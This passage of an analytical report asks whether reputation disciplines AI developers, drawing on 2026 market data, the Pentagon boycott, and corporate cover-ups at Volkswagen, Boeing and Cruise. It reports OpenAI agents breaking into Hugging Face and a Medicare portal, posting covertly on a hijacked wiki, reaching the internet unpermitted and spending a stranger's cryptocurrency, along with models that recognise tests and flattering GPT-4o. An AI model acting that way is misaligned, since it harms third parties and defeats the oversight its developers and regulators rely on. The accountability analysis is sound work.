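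Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the change followed a widespread backlash and that the two sides had not yet formally signed it on 3 March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had approached the Pentagon about it himself. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Altman admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Public opinion very likely had some effect. But departing users were only one part of the backlash, and OpenAI also had to consider its employees and politicians, so we can't tell from this episode how much the uninstalls alone achieved.

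The new clause forbids only "intentional" use for surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it is arguable whether it covers information an agency collects on Americans while looking for someone else. The published amendment also added nothing to the terms on autonomous weapons, the other subject of the dispute.

The public can read the clause but can't see whether the Pentagon obeys it, because the work is classified. OpenAI says it can verify compliance, since the models run on its own cloud systems and staff with security clearance stay involved. This may well be a better safeguard than a written promise alone. But a customer who returned to ChatGPT because of the amendment would still rely on OpenAI's word that the Pentagon is complying.

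The boycott was also a reaction to military use and surveillance, not to a safety failure. Users didn't need an investigation to learn what had happened because OpenAI announced the deal itself. Customers will rarely get such clear information about a developer's testing or its protection of model weights. But the deal didn't directly harm most ChatGPT users, and an accident that did might drive more of them away.

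### How long did it last?

The boycott lasted for weeks. Sensor Tower's figures in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) show that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about 200% above average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap between them stayed much narrower than before. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports that uninstalls had fallen closer to their usual level by June.

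Surveys can show whether the people who downloaded Claude kept using it. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who had used Claude rose from 3.0% on 3–5 March to 4.4% on 13–15 March, and was still 4.3% on 3–5 April. The increase amounts to about 3.5 million people.

This evidence is weak because only 50 to 90 people in each round said they used Claude. The upward trend is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant after correcting for the fact that ten services were tested. The first round took place after the boycott had begun, so there is no measure of how many people used Claude beforehand. Epoch AI warns that it can't tell from its survey whether any particular event caused the rise. It has since started a monthly survey, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which should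 provide a better baseline for the next controversy.

Over the longer period, Claude grew a great deal and ChatGPT did not shrink. The table combines three kinds of figures. The web traffic figures are estimates for seven chatbots from the analytics company Similarweb, published in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The survey results are from Edison Research, as reported in PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's own user counts come from CTV News and from Rocha's report on OpenAI's developer conference, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026).

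| Measure | Before or around the agreement | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's share of web visits | 64.5% (January) | 54.7% (April) | 56.6% (October) |
| Gemini's share of web visits | 23.3% (January) | 27.4% (April) | 24.7% (October) |
| Claude's share of web visits | 2.3% (January) | 8.2% (April) | 11.7% (October) |
| US adults who use ChatGPT weekly | 36% (February) | 43% (May) | No figure |
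| US adults who use Claude weekly | 4% (February) | 9% (May) | No figure |
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 900 million (late February) | No figure | 1.2 billion (September) |

The loss looked more dramatic when measured by market share. Pearl reports that by 31 May, ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market, based on unique users across apps and websites, had fallen to a record low of 46.4%, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) dates the first fall below 50% to March, the month of the boycott. But the same report says that in May ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users.

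A company's market share can fall while it gains users, if the market grows faster than the company does. A chatbot that goes from 600 of a market's 1,000 users to 700 of 1,500 gains 100 users, but its share drops from 60% to about 47%. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, so its growth doesn't prove that the boycott was harmless. OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users earlier in the year, according to CTV News, which attributes the delay to competition.

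Pearl reports that QuitGPT, the campaign group organising the boycott, says 4 million people have joined. Even if all of them had been weekly users and had left for good, OpenAI would have lost less than half a percent of its 900 million users.

### A bad reputation or better competitors?

ChatGPT's share of use was falling well before the Pentagon agreement. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported estimates from another data company, Apptopia, that ChatGPT's share of app use had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. Attributing ChatGPT's whole decline between early 2025 and May 2026 to the agreement would therefore greatly exaggerate the scandal's effect.

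Where ChatGPT's lost share went is a better clue, because something clearly changed for Claude around the time of the boycott. From October 2025 to January 2026, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell 8.6 percentage points, while Gemini gained 9.3 points and Claude gained nothing. From January to April, ChatGPT lost another 9.8 points, but Claude gained 5.9 and Gemini 4.1. Claude's visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March.

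The boycott may not have been the only cause of Claude's growth. Earlier in February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising into ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that awareness of Claude jumped between early and mid-February, before OpenAI signed the deal, and doubled from 21% to 42% of American adults by May. Edison Research partly credited both the advertisements and the dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute was partly free publicity, since it introduced many people to Claude as an alternative.

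ChatGPT lost at most roughly 5–6% of its web traffic to Claude in March. Claude gained 324 million visits that month, while ChatGPT's monthly total has stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion since July 2025. This estimate assumes that every additional visit to Claude would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT. The true figure is probably lower, because some visitors were new to chatbots or used both.

Google's distribution is a simpler explanation for Gemini's gains. Google can put Gemini in front of people who use Android phones, its search engine or its office software, and they don't need to think badly of OpenAI to try it. In a YouGov survey reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, the share of American users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points from February to July 2026, while Gemini gained 6.8 points and Microsoft's Copilot gained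 3. Microsoft, like Google, can promote its chatbot through software people already have.

Product quality matters too. Claude's visits rose another 24%, or 241 million, in October 2026, when no boycott was under way and Anthropic had just released three new models in little over two weeks. That gain was about three-quarters as large as the one in the month of the boycott, though Momentic notes that the data can't link the visits to any one release.

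### After the agent incidents and the Grok scandal

In July 2026, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, an incident much closer to a safety failure than the Pentagon deal. The overall figures show no clear sign that users left. ChatGPT's share of web visits rose from 53.7% in May to 57.4% in September. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a record 61 billion web and app sessions in September. Use had been flat for a year and began to grow again in July, the month the news broke.

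Revenue followed a similar path at first. OpenAI's sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters but then stalled, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations.

In *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) reports that insiders blame much of the stagnation on the poor reception of the new model, GPT-6.2. One early tester said he would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. But GPT-6.2 came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain why revenue failed to grow in October. Strong competition could be the reason, or a delayed reaction to the summer's incidents, especially among businesses that had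 to wait for a contract to end. The figures aren't enough to tell which.

Users had little reason to feel affected by the agent incidents, because the agents had attacked outside organisations and ChatGPT answered questions as well afterwards as before. Evidence from share prices also suggests that a company's reputational losses are small when it harms third parties.

The victims of xAI's image scandal in January 2026 were even easier to identify. People used the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Yet Fortune reported in early February that Grok's share of app use was 15.2%, its highest yet, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Grok's web visits kept rising until March, when they peaked at 326 million.

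Grok's web traffic then declined to 204 million visits in October. This could be a slow reaction to the scandal, but Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity also lost visits over the summer. Edison Research found that 7% of American adults used Grok weekly in February and 6% in May, a change well within the margin of error. Similarweb's estimates, reported in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, show its monthly US app users up 117% in a year. If the scandal drove people away in its first weeks, others more than replaced them. Some may even have come because of it, since it involved images that some customers wanted, mostly of people who probably weren't customers.

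### When users prefer the less safe product

Customers sometimes punish a developer for being careful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users who tried the new version before its release had liked it.

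The episode shows how customer satisfaction can mislead a developer. A user who asks whether a business plan is good may enjoy hearing "yes" and press thumbs-up, then lose money a year later without connecting the loss to the model's answer. If the developer trains the model to earn more such ratings, the model will increasingly favor answers users like over answers that would help them.

Four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Many campaigners wanted a familiar tone or a model that suited their writing, rather than flattery itself. But their campaign led OpenAI to keep selling a model with a known safety problem, about as quickly as the boycott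 later led it to amend a contract.

Many people also complain on social media that safer models refuse too many harmless requests. These complaints don't show that anyone switched, and Epoch AI's survey didn't ask people why they use a particular service. The best-documented customer to leave a developer over a refusal is the American government. It objected to the limits in Anthropic's terms, not to a chatbot declining its requests, and it had political motives that an ordinary company would not. Still, Anthropic lost a contract because it insisted on restrictions, and within hours a competitor had agreed to replace it.

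Anthropic may have gained more from the publicity than it lost on the contract. But a developer can't count on this, because few refusals make national news. When a business customer quietly moves to a less restrictive supplier, the more careful developer loses the business without gaining any public goodwill.

### Do business customers behave differently?

Business customers matter more to developers than the attention paid to app rankings suggests. In spring 2026, OpenAI said that businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue and would probably provide as much as consumers by the end of the year.

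The available figures don't show businesses punishing OpenAI for its agents' behaviour. Forlini reports OpenAI's claim that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, when the break-in became public. Some customers may have left while others spent much more. OpenAI doesn't publish full financial results, so outsiders can't see cancelled contracts or deals it failed to win.

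How easily a business can leave depends on what it has built. A software company that sends simple requests to a model can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Some companies use OpenRouter, a service that connects to many developers' models. Forlini cites OpenRouter data showing that Google's new Neon model gained market share within days of its release. These customers could leave an unsafe developer almost immediately, but the example suggests that they switch to get a better model.

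Leaving is harder for an organisation that has trained its staff on one system and connected it to its own records. Even the American government, which was eager to drop Anthropic, gave its agencies six months to do so. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that only 11% of businesses surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the market has changed a lot since 2025, but the result suggests that most businesses prefer to wait for their supplier to improve.

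Surveys of what managers look for in an AI supplier are easy to misread. A manager who ranks "security" highly may mean that the supplier must not leak the company's files. The ranking doesn't show whether the manager would pay to stop criminals from misusing the model against somebody else. Managers may also give the answer that sounds responsible. It would be more informative to know how many buyers rejected a cheaper or more capable model because its developer had poor safety practices.

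A consumer boycott might still affect businesses through their employees. Edison Research found in May that 40% of American adults used ChatGPT for personal purposes and 19% for work. People who prefer Claude at home may ask for it at work. The researchers consider it an open question how much these preferences influence what employers buy.

### What developers change under pressure

Public pressure leads developers to act, at least when the problem is visible. OpenAI rewrote its contract and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. After the image scandal, xAI first limited image generation on X, its social network, to paying subscribers, then blocked users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations and Grok's audience was still growing, so fear of the law explains xAI's change better than fear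 of losing customers.

Outsiders can easily confirm these changes by asking ChatGPT for an opinion on a terrible business plan, or by checking whether Grok still edits a photograph. Changes in how a company works are much harder to confirm. After the flattery episode, OpenAI also promised to test for the problem before future releases and to treat it as a reason to hold a model back. Keeping that promise could prevent far more harm than withdrawing one update, but only OpenAI knows how consistently it has done so.

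*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mainly on the press. It found that knowing which company was responsible did not necessarily lead to greater accountability. Whether and how a company responded depended heavily on who had built the system, whom it had harmed and how badly.

If reputation worked evenly, identifying who was at fault would matter more than this. The study probably misses some repairs, because a company can fix a fault without telling a journalist. But the archive also leaves out failures that never reached the press, where a company has least reason to act. The recorded responses therefore probably overstate how well companies behave when their failures go unreported.

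*RealHarm* (2025) collects publicly reported failures of applications that use language models, such as customer-service chatbots. Damage to reputation was the most common harm to the organisations running the applications. This is partly because the collection includes only publicly reported failures, which are bound to embarrass someone. The finding still supports Tsoy's assumption that the business deploying a chatbot suffers the embarrassment.

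The researchers also tested existing filters and moderation systems on the problematic conversations and found significant gaps in what they caught. A company under pressure might reasonably add such a filter, since it is quick to install and easy to announce. If the filter catches only some of the failures, customers will see that the company responded to the last scandal, but much of the risk will remain.

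Customers can be selective about what they notice, as Claude's growth in 2026 shows. Many people moved to Claude after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause, which had far more to do with preventing accidents than the contract dispute did, yet Claude's web traffic held steady through the summer and reached a record in October.

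## How have trusted brands hidden failures?

Customers can react only to failures they hear about, so a company with a valuable brand has a reason to hide failures as well as to prevent them. Which reason is stronger depends mainly on how likely outsiders are to discover a hidden failure.

Suppose a company's brand is worth $10 billion. Admitting a failure would cost it 10% of that value, and getting caught hiding one would cost 30%. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden failure, hiding it costs $600 million on average and admitting it costs $1 billion, so the company keeps quiet. Admitting the failure would be less expensive only if the chance of discovery were above one in three. That threshold is the same for a more valuable brand, because both losses grow in proportion to the brand's value.

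A fine for hiding a failure deters less famous companies more, because it doesn't grow with the value of the brand. A $1 billion fine raises the more famous company's average cost of hiding to $800 million, which is still less than the cost of confessing. A company with a $2 billion brand would confess, because it would lose $200 million by confessing and an average of $320 million by hiding.

A company that can hide a failure also has less reason to prevent one. Without the fine, a failure costs the first company $1 billion if it has to disclose it but only $600 million if it can hide it, so it will spend less on prevention.

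A trusted name can also discourage people from checking. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000 and finding a fault would be worth $1 million to the public. An inspection is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 5%, so an inspector who puts a trusted company's chance at 2% will inspect other companies instead. This is sensible while the company deserves its reputation, but a company that expects no inspection can become less careful. Journalists, however, have more reason to investigate a well-known company, because they can expect a scandal there to attract more readers.

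Reputation is therefore likely to encourage companies to prevent failures that customers would notice or journalists could easily document, and to conceal failures that only employees can see and that would be expensive to admit.

### The test that Volkswagen's cars could recognise

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they couldn't build a diesel engine that would meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still sell well. Engineers instead wrote software that could detect when a car was undergoing an official emissions test.

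Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests. In these tests, a laboratory runs the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds, so the steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the atmospheric pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect a test. During a test, the car used its pollution controls fully. On the road, the software turned them down, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

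Drivers couldn't see the pollution, and most of the people who breathed it weren't Volkswagen's customers. Customers did notice when parts of some cars' exhaust systems began to fail, around 2012. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the parts. They responded by making the cheating software better at recognising a test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and presented it to American regulators and customers as an improvement.

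A small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, uncovered the cheating. It had expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe, so it hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on real roads. In May 2014 the researchers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

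Official tests had missed Volkswagen's excess emissions for years because the company knew exactly what each test would involve and designed its software to pass. The road measurements revealed the emissions because they used conditions the software wasn't designed to detect. AI developers and auditors face a similar problem, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich, Fan and Ruzic, 2023) estimated that Volkswagen's fraud also reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2 billion. The paper used a model of car demand to separate the causes. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, which raised their sales, while others gave up on diesel, which lowered them. The largest effect was that buyers thought less of German carmakers in general.

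BMW lost sales even though its car had done well on the road. But buyers had some reason to be suspicious. In 2020 Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions tests. Volkswagen had no commercial reason to consider the $5.2 billion in lost sales, because none of those sales were its own.

### What Boeing withheld

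Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided on training. The pilots had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not correct the mistake. Manuals and training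 materials then left out MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

The House transportation committee (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had withheld information about safety problems with the aircraft. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing also discovered in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft, but it didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

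The FAA relied on Boeing's staff for much of the checking. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. The committee found that some of these employees knew about the ten-second result and didn't pass it on. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents reported signs of undue pressure. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

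Boeing's reputation only partly explains this arrangement. The FAA delegates work to other manufacturers too, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. Trust in Boeing may have mattered more after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing rewrote the software, but the second crash came three months later.

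### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that the department had learned about the rest from another agency.

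Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. They blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them. They also found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging.

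Two federal authorities and a California commission fined Cruise only about $2.1 million in total, and losing permission to operate hurt the company far more. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

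Cruise would almost certainly have lost less by giving a full account, especially since a human driver had started the crash. Regulators were also very likely to find out, because the robotaxi had recorded everything and they, unlike passengers, could demand the footage.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. For most of the ten days it reportedly took to tell Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible, although a claim relayed in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) suggests a cover-up. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, cites a Reuters report that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI took several more days to recognise its agent's role.

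Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face had stopped the attack by itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating an attack by agents on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that both attacks were part of the same incident. OpenAI told the public a day later.

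OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and credited its security team with discovering the activity. The announcement did not mention the earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed them on 26 August in its technical report, where it conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response". It also commissioned an outside analysis from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13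 July, which excluded the June alert.

OpenAI's silence about a second incident looks more deliberate. Starting in May, its agents used a dormant German wiki for programmers as a message board, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The same day, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cited two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps" while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in.

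OpenAI gave a different reason, saying it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already described. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also reports that a spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the posts did little obvious harm. But The Next Web argued in another article that OpenAI had been publishing general categories of risk while withholding specific instances. A customer told only that a model sometimes evades oversight can't judge how often this happens or how far the model goes.

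In the third incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved some data that wasn't public, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents released in parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems.

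The Australian government heard about OpenAI's Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI seems not to have known for about two-thirds of that time, but it knew for at least the last 29 days. It said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to the news site Bot Mutiny (*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Officials were angry (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The government was slow too. Nobody opened the notification email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days.

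| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September, through outsiders |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | To the government on 10 September |

Most of the delay over Hugging Face and Medicare came from poor monitoring. A company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, however much it fears for its reputation. That fear could lead it to invest in monitoring, unless its managers would rather not find problems they would then have to disclose.

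The law did little to speed up disclosure. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that American transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident. OpenAI has signed a European code with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to regulators, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting duties apply only once a model is on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research and never went on sale.

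### Does candour pay?

OpenAI became much more open in September. It published a framework for disclosing misalignment and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had described 19 cases on a public page (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

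In one reported case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that it could do so because the details were public. Most of the cases date from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. But the latest, from 6 October, was public within ten days, so disclosure has become faster.

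OpenAI may have concluded that candour is good for its reputation. Admitting failures had done it little harm, since use of ChatGPT grew through the summer, and hiding them had become riskier because outsiders had just exposed the wiki incident. Admitting failures also does less damage when competitors do the same. Sabin notes that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

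Legal pressure may also explain why OpenAI published the page. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena in August, and other states had told it to preserve documents, well before California sued in November. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably have preferred to publish the cases rather than risk investigators finding them first. The page may well reflect concern for reputation, but OpenAI created it only after outsiders had done the checking.

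Readers also can't tell what OpenAI has left out, because only OpenAI can compare the 19 published cases with its internal records. The framework is voluntary, and the report on the hospital data doesn't name the government website.

### The pledge that Anthropic rewrote

A company can also build its reputation on a promise that it later changes. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were. Each level required protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release if a model's abilities required protections that the company did not have ready.

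Anthropic changed the policy several times. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied the third level to a model, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude some threats from its own insiders. The third major version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

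In its announcement, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without help from governments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

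These are serious arguments, but most of them also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already knew it had competitors. A promise to pause only if everyone else does commits a company to very little. Chris Painter of METR, who also spoke to *Time*, took the change as a sign that safety methods were falling behind the models' abilities. He warned that without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

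In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Customers could learn more from these reports than from the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, so customers already had to trust its judgment about when the pledge applied.

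Anthropic announced the change, so this was not concealment. In November it also postponed training its next model, although its policy no longer required it to. A company can evidently be careful without a binding promise, but nobody choosing a supplier in March could have known that Anthropic would be.

### What employees reveal

Hiding a failure becomes riskier as more employees know about it. Suppose 100 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 63%, compared with less than 10% if only ten know. If the company fires someone for talking and everyone else becomes half as likely to speak, the 63% chance drops to 39%. Volkswagen's engineers kept their secret for about nine years, so the chance per person can clearly be very small.

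Several safety researchers left leading AI developers in 2026 and publicly explained why. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a group of departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left that week and wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026).

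Buyers can't do much with statements this general. They show that someone with inside knowledge is worried, but they rarely describe a failed test or a safeguard the company skipped. People who leave may also have other grievances, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can disclose.

David Robinson's departure is more informative because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders depend on. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism doesn't identify an error in any particular report, so a customer wouldn't know which ones to doubt.

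On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

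Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the evidence. AI developers need to protect secrets, some of which would help thieves or attackers, and safety researchers can mishandle information. But the remaining employees will judge from the dismissals how risky it is to talk to an outside evaluator. The three dismissed employees wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, OpenAI can now keep failures quiet more easily, whatever its reasons for the dismissals.

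Employees kept talking anyway, and on 24 November Mills reported in Axios that many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company also said it might slow down, which it did six days later.

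No customer could have learned this from using ChatGPT or Claude, because the models in question weren't on sale. The report gave the public a warning, but it relied on unnamed employees' opinions, and readers couldn't see the test results behind them.

### Failures that nobody counts

We know about the failures at Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise because someone discovered what the companies had hidden. Companies that hid a failure successfully don't appear in any list of scandals, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often concealment works. Three known cases would imply about nine hidden failures in total if a third come to light, but 60 if only one in twenty does.

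*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The study based its estimate on how often fraud then emerged at these companies compared with others. The share that comes to light could be lower for AI safety failures, since public companies at least have to publish financial accounts and pay someone to audit them.

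A record of scandals also omits the cases where reputation prevented misconduct. If a carmaker decides not to cheat because it fears damaging its reputation, newspapers have nothing to report. So a list of trusted brands that hid failures can't show that trusted brands behave worse than unknown ones, or even that they often behave badly. To find out, researchers would need to inspect a random sample of famous and obscure AI developers without warning and compare the results.

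Nobody has done this for AI, and published incident counts are a misleading alternative. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to search its old records. A developer that has never searched its records can honestly report that it knows of no incidents, and may therefore look safer than OpenAI.

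## How well has certification worked in other markets?

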